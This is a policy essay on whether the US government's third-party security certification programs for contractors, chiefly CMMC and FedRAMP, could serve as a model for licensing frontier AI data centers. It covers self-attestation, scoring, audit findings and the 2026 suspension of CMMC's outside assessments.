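# Third-Party Security Certification of Private Contractors as a Template for Compute Licensing

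## What a security certificate is and where a compute license would use one

In third-party security certification, an outside assessor examines how a company protects sensitive information and states whether the company meets a written standard. The US government uses it to check private firms that hold government data. Its two largest programs are the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for companies that work for the Pentagon, and FedRAMP, for cloud services that federal agencies use.

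A compute (computing power) license is a much newer idea and still mostly a proposal. It would be a government permit, with conditions, to operate a data center or cluster above a set size for AI work. The obvious candidates are frontier facilities, the few dozen largest sites where companies train or run the most capable AI models. Security is an obvious condition because a trained model is a set of files, called weights, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A government that wanted this condition could adapt the certification system it already uses for contractors, so that system's record is evidence about how the license would work.

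The appeal of licensing a data center comes from three properties of compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical methods for regulating AI chips. Compute is detectable, because training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. These properties help a regulator find a site, measure it and cut it off, but they don't show whether the site is secure, for example whether a former employee's password still works. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about how chips are used. It says the location and ownership of AI chips "can only tell a regulator so much", since a few large cloud companies own most of the suitable data centers and rent them out to customers.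 A regulator can judge a site's size from outside, but to assess its security, the regulator needs someone to inspect it or has to take the operator's word.

### From a company's word to a license

Suppose a license requires that only named employees, each using a password and a physical key, can access the servers that hold model weights.

The simplest way to find out whether the operator meets the condition is to ask for a self-attestation, a company's own formal statement that it meets a security standard. An executive signs a statement that the access controls are in place and work. The statement has some force because a prosecutor can later compare it with what the company knew. But it doesn't prove that the controls work, since the executive may be lying or may be relying in good faith on a subordinate who overlooked the backup servers.

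A regulator can require a company to be certified by an outside assessor. Certification is the assessor's statement that the company meets a standard. The assessor reads the access policy, interviews the administrators, compares the live accounts with the staff list and tries to log in with a former employee's account. If the controls meet the standard, the assessor certifies the site. The certificate covers only the systems inside an agreed boundary, as they were during the visit, and only the requirements in that standard. It does not cover an account that an administrator opens carelessly the following week, or a weakness that the drafters of the standard did not think of but an intruder could exploit.

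The statement is also only as reliable as the assessor making it, who may lack the skill for the job or may want to keep a paying customer happy. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which a higher body examines the assessor and finds it competent and impartial enough to certify. The Cyber AB, the private body that oversees assessors in CMMC, quotes the international definition in *CMMC Accreditation*, which describes accreditation as an attestation "conveying formal demonstration of its competence", where "its" refers to the assessor. This definition doesn't cover the data center, so an accredited assessor can still assess the site poorly, and the accreditation body might not know.

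The CMMC rule adopts two international standards for these roles, according to *Incorporation by reference* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistency of organizations that perform inspections. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the equivalent requirements for the accreditation bodies that assess those organizations. Accreditation bodies need outside recognition too, and the Cyber AB has described itself as seeking international recognition under ISO/IEC 17011.

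Someone still has to decide whether the data center may run. In the federal programs, that decision is an authorization, in which a government official accepts the remaining risk and lets a system be used. Some risk nearly always remains. Suppose the assessor reports that the access controls work but that the site erases its entry logs after a week. The official can accept this for six months, require a repair first, or refuse. The official may also refuse a system that has a certificate, or authorize one with a known fault. An authorization establishes that a person with the power to decide took responsibility for the decision, but it does not fix the fault. This matters more for a frontier facility than for an ordinary government system. An agency that authorizes a cloud service is mainly accepting a risk to its own data and operations, while an official who authorized a frontier facility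 would be accepting, on behalf of the public, the risk that someone steals a model and misuses it.

A license is the legal permission an operator needs to run the site, and an operator who breaks its conditions can lose it. One official might well issue the authorization and the license in a single act, but the authorization is a decision that the remaining risk is tolerable, while the license makes operating lawful. A regulator could grant a license after the whole sequence of accreditation, certification and authorization, or after reading a signed form, so the license gives no information about the access controls unless one also knows what the regulator accepted as proof.

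### Data center and model rules in late 2026

Neither the United States nor Singapore licenses frontier facilities specifically, although Singapore has come fairly close. In the United States, the 2026 licensing debate has mostly been about models. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government a new model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy forum, noted that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute.

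Others think the label "voluntary" is misleading. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as de facto licensing and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, because the administration has not published it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. They may be right about models, but a compute license would be a different instrument. A license on the site would apply from the first day of training, months before a company has a finished model to hand over for pre-release access, and an intruder can copy half-trained weights during those months.

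Existing American rules for large data centers come from electricity regulation. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, created a registration class for computing sites with at least 20 megawatts of connected capacity at a single high-voltage connection (Nixon Peabody, 2026). A 2025 Texas law covers electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *State Regulation of Data Centers in 2026* (2026), developers must pay for grid studies and show that they control their sites, and utilities have procedures for disconnecting them in an emergency. A frontier facility would have trouble staying below these thresholds, so the sites are easier to list. Nobody checks access controls under these rules. Some export-control rules set security conditions for data centers that receive American chips, but they govern the chips' export, not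 the operation of large sites in general.

Singapore will license data centers under the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its parliament passed on October 7, 2026, according to *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (Lee, 2026). The bill creates a security and resilience licence for data centers of 10 megawatts or more and large cloud providers, and an energy efficiency licence that starts at 3 megawatts. According to Singapore Law Watch, operators will need their licences by mid-2027, and the government will settle the detailed requirements from 2027 onward.

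The aim is to keep banks, hospitals and other users of these services running. About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centers and their operators cross the thresholds, on Lee's figures, and the average site has a capacity of only about 23 megawatts. The security licence also has gaps that a frontier facility might well fall into. The digital ministry explained in its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (MDDI, 2026) that the licence covers data centers serving parties unrelated to the operator. An AI developer that built a site purely to train its own models would apparently need only the energy licence. Where an operator rents out space, the ministry does not intend the requirements to reach customers' own equipment, which would include an AI company's servers and the model weights on them.

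Singapore has set out more fully than most countries how an operator would prove its security. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), in the version tabled in September, lets the regulator order an audit by "the licensee or an auditor approved or appointed by the Authority". The regulator's own officers may also enter a site and inspect its systems, with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant. The regulator can therefore choose among self-assessment, outside assessment and government inspection. To limit the burden on industry, the ministry says it will, where possible, "leverage existing industry-recognised audits and certifications", so certificates designed for commercial customers could become evidence for a government license. An operator that fails its security duties faces a penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore,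 whichever is higher, and the regulator may suspend or revoke its license in grave cases.

South Korea may follow with an operating license aimed more directly at AI. The license is part of a bill to promote AI data centers, introduced in the National Assembly on January 8, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation.

### Outside assessment in the licensing and registration proposals

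Proposals to license or register large clusters tend to be precise about which sites they cover and much vaguer about who would check them.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposes an early industry version, in which AI systems that control power grids, water supplies or similar infrastructure would run "only in licensed AI infrastructure". To get the license, an operator would have to add a separate layer of protection that lets people intervene when the application's own safeguards fail. The requirement depends on how the AI is used, not on the size of the site, so it only partly overlaps with a compute license. Microsoft names no outside assessor in its description of this license. It does expect "close and regular coordination" between operators, their infrastructure providers and regulators, but as part of testing and monitoring the AI systems themselves. Separately, it proposes that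 companies selling critical AI systems to the government "self-attest" to following a federal framework for managing AI risk.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Senator Romney and four colleagues, defined the data centers it covered by a computing capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, at 16-bit precision, which would make a far larger site than Singapore's 10 megawatts. A new office in the Department of Commerce would have set up reporting procedures and hired staff who knew AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics "to conduct pre-deployment reviews" of models. For models, at least, the sponsors wanted government employees to do the reviews. AGORA (2024), a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

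*Certified Safe* (2024), a scheme for government approval of frontier models, starts from the same figure of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which an executive order then in force used for reporting. It calls for stronger reporting or at least active enforcement, which "may involve site inspections of new large data centers". Inspections would go beyond paperwork, but the sentence does not specify whether the inspector would come from a government agency or a private firm, or what the inspector would look for.

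Senator Mark Warner's package of July 2026 covers AI models and data centers in separate bills. One bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency could advise on the release but not block it, and the law firm King & Spalding calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The other bill would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowing violations. The only outside certificate in the firm's account of that bill is LEED, a rating for environmentally sound buildings. An AI data center would generally need LEED Gold or higher, or an approved equivalent, to keep a valuable tax deduction. At least one senator is therefore willing to make a large financial benefit depend on a private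 certificate, though this one covers a building's environmental performance.

Private checking of security-related claims has more support for AI models than for data centers. A June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte includes a section on audits by "independent verification organizations" among its rules for frontier developers. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body for frontier AI, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Either proposal could grow into a system of accredited assessors, though neither is a plan for inspecting data centers.

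### CMMC and FedRAMP as test cases

CMMC and FedRAMP are the natural places to look for evidence because they already have most of what a compute license would need: a written standard, private assessors, a body to vouch for the assessors, and officials who act on the results. They also address a similar problem, which is keeping capable intruders, including foreign states, away from information on private companies' computers. CMMC leads to a certificate that makes a company eligible for certain contracts, while FedRAMP leads to an official's decision to use a service, so together they cover both certification and authorization. The companies involved also overlap considerably, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services to the government and run many of the data centers that can train large models. The Pentagon also has years of experience with the cheaper alternative, in which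 contractors score their own security and report the result. An important limit of the comparison is that both programs rest on the government's power as a customer, and a company that finds the terms too onerous can give up the government's business. A frontier facility that failed to get a license would have to stop operating, which gives its owner far more reason to fight an unfavorable finding and gives officials more reason to hesitate before making one.

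## Self-attestation and the gap between claimed and measured security

Pentagon contractors have vouched for their own security since the mid-2010s under a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. (DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules.) The clause applies to companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information such as export-controlled technical data. These companies must provide "adequate security" for the information, report cyber incidents to the Pentagon, and pass the same duties on to subcontractors who handle it.

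Adequate security means, at a minimum, meeting the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some are technical, such as encrypting CUI on mobile devices, and others are procedural, such as escorting visitors. Contractors had until December 31, 2017 to comply, according to a timeline from NDIA (2019), a defense industry association. They attested to their own compliance and supported the claim with two documents they wrote themselves. The system security plan describes the company's systems and how they meet the requirements, and the plan of action describes how and when the company will meet any that remain. A company could therefore call itself compliant while some of its controls were planned but not yet in place.

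### How the score works

In June 2020 the Pentagon issued a scoring method, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces. A company starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it doesn't meet. It loses 5 points if the failure could let an intruder significantly exploit the network or steal CUI, 3 if the effect is specific and confined, and 1 if it is limited or indirect. Only encryption and multifactor authentication (logging in with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical token) can earn partial credit.

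Suppose an invented company, Harlow Machining, makes housings for missile guidance units and has six failures:

| Failure at Harlow | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Only administrators and remote staff use multifactor authentication | 3 |
| Nobody controls which USB drives staff plug in | 5 |
| Nobody scans the network for known weaknesses | 5 |
| Nobody fixes such weaknesses according to their risk | 1 |
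| Former employees' accounts stay open | 5 |
| The login page allows unlimited password guesses | 1 |

Harlow loses 20 points and scores 90. It also needs a plan of action for each failure, or it loses another 3 points. The plans don't restore any of the 20 points, because a control that is 75% installed still counts as missing.

The lowest possible score is minus 203. Forty-two requirements are worth 5 points each (210 in all), 14 are worth 3 (42), two with partial credit are worth up to 5 (10), and 51 are worth 1 (51). The total is 313 points, and 110 minus 313 is minus 203. The remaining requirement, the system security plan, has no point value because a company without a plan can't get a score. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* uses the same weights, so the score carried over into CMMC.

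The company posts its total, called an SPRS score, in the Pentagon's Supplier Performance Risk System database. Pentagon buyers see the total but not the individual failures behind it. A company that lacks only multifactor authentication would post 105, while one with six minor faults would post 104 and look slightly worse.

The Pentagon's assessment method assigns "Low" confidence to a self-assessment, "Medium" to a review of the security plan by trained Pentagon staff, and "High" to an assessment in which those staff verify the controls. A self-assessment is also based on the company's own security plan, so a server missing from the plan may never affect the score.

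### The 2019 audit of contractor networks

The most detailed public look at contractors' networks, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), predates the score. The Secretary of Defense requested it in June 2018. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. The sample was not statistical, so the results cannot be projected onto the rest. Seventeen of the 26 dropped out because their contracts had expired, they had no CUI, or they kept it only on government systems. The auditors added one company they had criticized the year before and excluded another from the control tests because it used government equipment, which left nine companies for those tests.

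None of the nine companies had multifactor authentication on every workstation when the audit began, though two fixed this during the audit. Six had not fixed known weaknesses by their own deadlines, and six did not properly protect CUI on removable media such as USB drives. Three did not match people's access to their duties, and two did not scan their networks for weaknesses. At one company, 432 of the 638 weaknesses found in a July 2018 scan were still there in September, including 37 critical ones. Another had not installed a fix that had been available since 2011.

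Some of the other counts are weaker evidence of noncompliance. The auditors faulted seven companies for weak passwords and eight for their settings on locking idle screens or blocking repeated login attempts. But NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length or maximum number of failed logins, and the auditors were partly applying the stricter rules for the Pentagon's own systems. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer rejected their recommendation to extend those rules to contractors. The NIST list does explicitly require multifactor authentication, and all nine companies fell short of that requirement months after the deadline. A sample of nine can't establish a failure rate for the whole defense industry, but a result this uniform is unlikely to be chance.

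The Pentagon's offices had mostly not checked contractors' compliance. A 2017 policy memo said the clause added no requirement for the government to monitor how contractors implemented the NIST list. A Navy lawyer told the auditors that one company's self-certification was sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors were fully compliant because they had written security plans, although one of them had acknowledged that it lacked full multifactor authentication and had listed the gap in its plan of action.

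The Pentagon created CMMC in response to the audit, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office.

### Reported scores and verified scores

The audit showed that controls were missing, but it could not show how much contractors overstate their scores because the scores didn't exist yet. Measuring that requires both a reported and a verified score for each company, in a sample not chosen for unusually good or bad security. Little public data of this kind exists.

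The Pentagon's assessment team, DIBCAC, is best placed to collect data on the gap between claimed and measured security. Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* reported that DIBCAC's 2019 pilot covered some of the Pentagon's "largest contractors", which presumably have better security departments than a small machine shop. Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* reported that DIBCAC later planned a broader survey of companies that had given themselves a range of scores. That design would have been much more informative, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the results. Some verified scores become public in fraud cases, such as the minus 170 that DIBCAC gave the Alabama contractor LOGZONE, but these are unrepresentative because prosecutors choose bad cases.

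A yearly survey commissioned by the consulting firm CyberSheath gives a rough picture of the scores contractors report. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports an average of plus 51 in 2026, up from plus 33 in 2025. Mondaq's *Study Suggests Only 4% of DoD Contractors Are Ready for CMMC* reports an average of minus 12 from an earlier edition. Yet the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. CyberSheath has a commercial interest in contractors feeling unprepared, and nobody checked the scores.

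The survey is still useful as a record of what contractors admit, and many evidently admit to falling short. A company that reports plus 51 is conceding that it lost 59 points, which means it has at least 12 unmet requirements more than eight years after the deadline. Among contractors that had completed a third-party assessment, 63% said they passed on the first attempt, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. These contractors were assessed early, and 97% of them had paid for outside help, so the pass rate for all contractors would probably be lower.

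### Lying, misreading and not knowing

A score can be too high for different reasons. Harlow's true score is 90. If the owner knows this and posts 110 to keep a contract, the owner is lying. If the IT manager misreads the rules and counts USB control and network scanning as met because the company has budgeted for both, Harlow posts 100, although plans earn no points. Or Harlow might have an old file server full of missile drawings that nobody listed in the security plan, with faults that the rest of the network doesn't have. Its true score would then be below 90, and it would post 90 in good faith. A buyer couldn't tell from the score which of these had happened.

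The Inspector General's auditors did not try to separate lying from error, but their interviews suggest that lying does not explain all of the gap between claimed and measured security, or perhaps even most of it. An official at one company said it didn't consider multifactor authentication necessary because it had strong physical security. That looks like a misreading of the NIST list, which requires both. Another company locked accounts after three wrong passwords but allowed three more tries every 25 minutes, so an intruder could keep guessing indefinitely.

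Other companies didn't know enough about their own systems to describe them accurately. At one, the parent company scanned the network every night and sent a list of patches to install, but not the weaknesses it had found. Another had set up activity reports for only 18 of the more than 200 assets on its network. The Pentagon had the same trouble on a larger scale, because its contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI. As recently as August 2026, several industry groups told the Pentagon that unclear marking of CUI was one of the biggest sources of cost and confusion in CMMC, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by a compliance software company. Contractors need to know which files are CUI before they can reliably say which systems they have to protect.

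These causes call for different remedies. The threat of a penalty may deter someone from lying, but it has much less effect on someone who believes what they are signing. Clearer guidance helps a company that misreads the standard, but it does nothing about a forgotten server, which someone has to find.

Some of the audit's failures don't fit any of the three, because the companies knew about the problems and said so. One system administrator knew the contract required multifactor authentication but called it a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at another company said there were too many unrepaired weaknesses to track. These companies needed money, or a customer willing to withhold the contract. An outside assessor would have told them little they didn't already know.

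### Why the government still relies on it

One advantage of self-attestation is that it can cover many companies quickly. The Pentagon buys from roughly 200,000 companies, and all of them can fill in a form within a month without waiting for an assessor. In 2019 an official at the agency that administers many defense contracts told the auditors that it lacked the resources to review every contractor it oversees. Self-attestation also gives assessors answers to check. Even the Pentagon's "High" assessment begins with the contractor scoring itself, and assessors then compare its answers with what they find.

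Self-assessment is also cheaper, though by how much is unclear. When the Pentagon suspended CMMC's third-party phase in July 2026, it cited Small Business Administration figures of about $388,600 for a self-assessment and $593,800 for third-party certification, according to Secureframe. By those figures, self-assessment saves a company about a third. GAO reports much lower Pentagon estimates from 2021, ranging from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment. The Small Business Administration figures presumably include much of the cost of meeting the requirements, which a company has to pay whoever assesses it.

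With the third-party phase suspended, the Pentagon now relies on self-assessments and what the Department of War's *About CMMC* calls "select government-led assessments". A contractor with controlled unclassified information (CUI) scores itself every three years and affirms every year that it still complies.

Civilian agencies may soon rely on self-attestation as well. On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the government's general purchasing rules, re-proposed a rule on CUI that would cover civilian contractors too. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), contractors would have to meet Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, which is newer than the version the Pentagon uses, and report incidents within 72 hours. Bidders that fall short would have to disclose the gaps and submit a plan for closing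 them. Secureframe describes the checking as self-attestation backed by ordinary contract administration, with no private or government assessors. The council has said it intends to finalize the rule before the end of 2026.

The proposal addresses part of the problem the auditors found in 2019. For each purchase that involves CUI, the agency would fill in a form stating what information the contractor will handle and whether the information will be kept in a government facility or elsewhere. If agencies fill in the forms properly, contractors would no longer have to guess what they are protecting. But the form would not help a company find the copies its own employees have made.

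### The same causes at a frontier facility

A large security staff would prevent most misreading of the requirements. Harlow's IT manager has to interpret 110 requirements on top of routine IT work, while a company that runs a frontier facility can hire specialists to do it. Some misreading would probably persist in the first years because a standard for protecting model weights would be new. Engineers could disagree in good faith about whether it covered the weights of a half-trained model, for example.

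Lying would become riskier, because more employees would know the true state of the site and any of them could report a false statement. It would also become more tempting, because the company could lose its license if it answered honestly. An executive might avoid knowingly lying by not asking the security team about problems before signing.

Ignorance is the cause most likely to persist. A bigger staff can keep a better inventory, but it has far more to track, and researchers may copy weights to other machines for testing and forget to delete them. Responsibility may also be split, as it was at the company whose parent ran the scans. The building's operator may be unable to see inside the servers of the AI developer renting it, and the developer may know little about the door locks or maintenance contractors. An executive could then sign an accurate summary of everything the staff had reported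 and still be wrong about where the weights were.

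## How CMMC certifies defense contractors and why its third-party phase was suspended

The Pentagon built CMMC to send outside assessors into tens of thousands of companies like Harlow Machining. An assessor might find the old file server, full of missile drawings, that Harlow forgot to list in its security plan. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended its plan to require these visits widely, four months before the requirement was due to start.

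The assessors work for private firms called CMMC third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs) and follow a procedure in federal regulation (32 CFR Part 170). The suspension did not amend that regulation. A contractor can still hire a C3PAO and earn a certificate, although the Pentagon has stopped asking for one.

### The three levels

The Pentagon office that needs the work chooses a CMMC level for each contract, according to how sensitive the information is. GAO describes the levels this way:

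| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Assessor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself | 1 year |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI unrelated to defense | 110 | The company itself | 3 years |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | 110 | A C3PAO | 3 years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own team | 3 years |

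Federal contract information is non-public information that a company gets or produces under a government contract, such as a delivery schedule. It is less sensitive than CUI, and the 15 requirements for protecting it are basic. At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a separate list that NIST wrote to counter patient, well-funded intruders. A company needs a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO before DIBCAC will assess it for Level 3. So the Pentagon planned to have private assessors, and then its own, examine the contractors that foreign states most want to break into. A frontier facility would resemble these contractors more than Harlow.

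### A Level 2 certification at Harlow

Harlow first draws a boundary around the systems to be assessed. Under the rule, each item's treatment depends on what it does with CUI. The engineers' workstations and the main file server hold missile drawings, so the C3PAO tests them against all 110 requirements. The firewall is also inside the boundary because it protects those systems, but the C3PAO checks it only against the requirements relevant to that function. The payroll computer can stay outside if Harlow has properly separated it from everything that handles CUI.

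The computer-controlled milling machine is assessed less strictly because it is operational technology, meaning equipment that runs a physical process. Secureframe explains that a contractor has to document and manage such equipment, but the assessor does not test it against the full list. Yet the machine cuts metal using files that Harlow makes from the missile drawings.

A small boundary is cheaper to secure, so companies have good reason to build a separate network just for CUI. The Cyber AB did this when it had to meet the same 110 requirements. In its August reply to the Pentagon's questions about reform, the Cyber AB (2026) also complained that companies get too little guidance on outside IT providers. Harlow would have to work out on its own whether its provider counts as a cloud company and, if so, establish that the provider's service has a valid FedRAMP status or meets an equivalent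 standard.

The C3PAO checks whether the boundary makes sense, but it works largely from Harlow's diagrams and inventories, so it could also miss the forgotten file server. Unlike a form, though, an assessor who asks an engineer where the older drawings are has a decent chance of finding it.

The assessors then check whether the company meets the 110 requirements by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. NIST breaks the requirements into 320 assessment objectives, each of which an assessor can find to be true or false. The requirement for multifactor authentication has four objectives. The company must have identified its administrator accounts, and it must use multifactor authentication when administrators log in directly, when they log in over the network, and when ordinary users log in over the network. Harlow's administrators use multifactor authentication but its office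 staff do not, so it meets three of the four objectives and fails the requirement. Harlow generally has until ten business days after the active assessment to produce better evidence on a failed requirement.

The C3PAO then adds up the score. A company with the maximum of 110 gets final Level 2 status. One with at least 88 (80%) may get conditional status and finish the remaining work afterwards. *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, from the accounting and consulting firm BDO, notes that the same threshold applies to companies that assess themselves.

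Harlow would fail despite its score of 90. The rule lets a company postpone all but a few of the 1-point requirements, but none worth more, with one exception for encryption. Four of Harlow's six unmet requirements are worth more than 1 point each: those on multifactor authentication, USB drives, network scanning and former employees' accounts. If Harlow fixes those four, its score rises to 108 and it qualifies for conditional status, with a written plan to meet the other two by repairing known weaknesses according to their risk and limiting password guesses. Another company could qualify with as many as 22 requirements unmet, if each was worth 1 point and could be postponed.

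Harlow would have 180 days to finish the repairs, and a C3PAO would have to return to confirm them. If Harlow missed the deadline, its conditional status would expire. If it succeeded, its final status would last three years from the date of the conditional one. A company with conditional status from March 1, 2026 would therefore need a new assessment by March 1, 2029, even if it closed its last gap in late August 2026.

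Between assessments, a senior official at Harlow has to make the yearly affirmation. The status lapses if nobody does, according to the Department of War. Assessors don't visit in the meantime unless something prompts them to, so for most of the three years the certificate depends on the kind of self-attestation that CMMC was supposed to improve on.

Under eCFR's *Title 32*, the Pentagon's program office may investigate reports that raise doubts about a company's security. These can come from the Cyber AB, a C3PAO or anyone who knows how the company handles security. The office may also send DIBCAC to assess the company. If DIBCAC finds that the company falls short, its result overrides the recorded status.

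### The rollout from 2019 to 2025

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019, required the Pentagon to create a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The first version of CMMC followed in early 2020 and had five levels. It combined the NIST requirements with practices the Pentagon had devised, and even companies at the lowest level needed an outside assessor. In November 2020 the Pentagon signed its no-cost contract with the body now known as the Cyber AB, and an interim rule took effect at the end of that month.

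Contractors found the framework complicated and its requirements too numerous, and they objected particularly to the price of outside assessments. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the industry, raised many of these concerns. The Pentagon responded to many of these complaints in November 2021, nearly five years before the suspension, by reducing the five levels to three. According to an earlier GAO report, it also dropped the practices it had added itself and some of the assessment requirements. Companies at Level 1, and some at Level 2, could now assess themselves instead of paying for an outside assessment.

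The simpler version spent three years in rulemaking before the Department of Defense published the final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), on October 15, 2024. The rule gave the Pentagon a way to confirm that a contractor had put the required measures in place and was maintaining them for the length of the contract. But a second rule had to write CMMC into contracts, and it faced the Trump administration's demand that agencies remove ten rules for every new one. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) reported that officials were still pushing the second rule forward in March 2025 with "a hope and a prayer". The Pentagon published that rule in September 2025.

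Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessments. The Pentagon planned to introduce C3PAO certification in Phase 2, a year later, and Level 3 assessments in Phase 3, in November 2027. Phase 4, in November 2028, would have extended the requirements to all contracts that involve the relevant information. By March 2026, the Navy, the Air Force and the Army Corps of Engineers had put CMMC requirements into solicitations, and some Pentagon solicitations already called for C3PAO certification, according to Secureframe.

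### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended Phase 2 and every later milestone. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) called the suspension a surprise reversal after rulemaking dating back to 2019.

Under the suspension, contracting officers had to remove existing requirements for C3PAO and DIBCAC assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from signed contracts at the next renewal option or routine modification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The suspension included Level 3 assessments, even though government employees carry them out and a shortage of private firms does not directly affect them.

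The Pentagon gave cost as one reason for the suspension. The official announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed CMMC for "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were forcing innovative companies out of defense work. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of buying, said the pause would keep companies in the industry "who would otherwise be forced out of the market". The department did not say how many companies had left.

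The other reason was a shortage of assessors. Davies said there were too few to finish the necessary evaluations by the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). The Small Business Administration said there were about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small firms.

That comparison overstates how bad November would have been. Two weeks before the suspension, the Cyber AB had explained at a public meeting that certification requirements could start to appear in new solicitations on November 10. Many companies would not have needed a certificate until a later contract came up. But the worry was reasonable. GAO had found in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors, and that officials were counting on waivers, which would not solve the underlying problem.

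### What the cost estimates include

In a news release welcoming the suspension, the Small Business Administration (2026) said total compliance costs for a small firm "can reach" about $593,800 with third-party certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. The release gives no breakdown. Overwatch Tools' *Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (2026), from a company that sells compliance packages, rightly points out that these total costs are ceilings. They are not the price of an audit, and a typical firm may pay much less.

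The two figures describe different groups of firms, so the difference of about $205,000 between them does not isolate the cost of an outside assessor. The firms that need a certificate handle defense-related CUI and may have more to protect.

Estimates for the assessment alone are far lower. The IT company SSE quotes a Pentagon analysis that puts a small firm's C3PAO assessment at about $101,752 and its self-assessment at about $34,277. By those numbers, switching to self-assessment saves roughly $67,500, or about a ninth of the SBA's larger total. PreVeil, which sells secure email and file storage to contractors, puts the outside assessment at only $30,000 to $50,000 in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*. It attributes much of that cost to a rule that every assessment needs a team of three, however small the company.

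Most of the rest pays for security that the Pentagon has required of contractors since the end of 2017. The Cyber AB's account of its own preparation gives a fair idea of where the money goes. It has a small IT staff, so it hired an outside provider to run and protect its systems, and it bought Microsoft's expensive cloud service for government data. It also wrote a large set of policies and procedures, paid for a practice assessment, and now has to keep everything up to date. Only the practice assessment was purely a cost of being checked. The policies and procedures were partly a cost of being checked too, since the Cyber AB wrote some of them in the wording its advisers thought would satisfy an assessor.

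Federal News Network obtained similar evidence from the wider industry. According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of that reporting by the cybersecurity company Hive Systems, internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses to the department's request for comments, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also complained about assessors' fees.

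The cost complaint still has some basis. A company that has never done the work its contracts already require may have avoided most of the expense for years, and has to pay it when an assessment approaches. For that company, certification does cost several hundred thousand dollars. The suspension saves it that money mainly by letting it keep postponing the work.

Contractors can also recover some of the expense, because the Pentagon lets them build compliance costs into the rates they charge. In 2025 officials were warning program managers to budget for the higher rates. This arrangement helps a company with steady Pentagon work much more than a newcomer, which has to pay for compliance before it has won a contract.

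### The case for keeping outside assessment

In its reply to the Pentagon, the Cyber AB conceded that CMMC needed reform but insisted that the program was working "as originally scoped and designed". Contractors had earned about 2,000 Level 2 certificates since early 2025, and the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the rollout was due to finish. The Cyber AB oversees those assessors, so it has an interest in keeping them.

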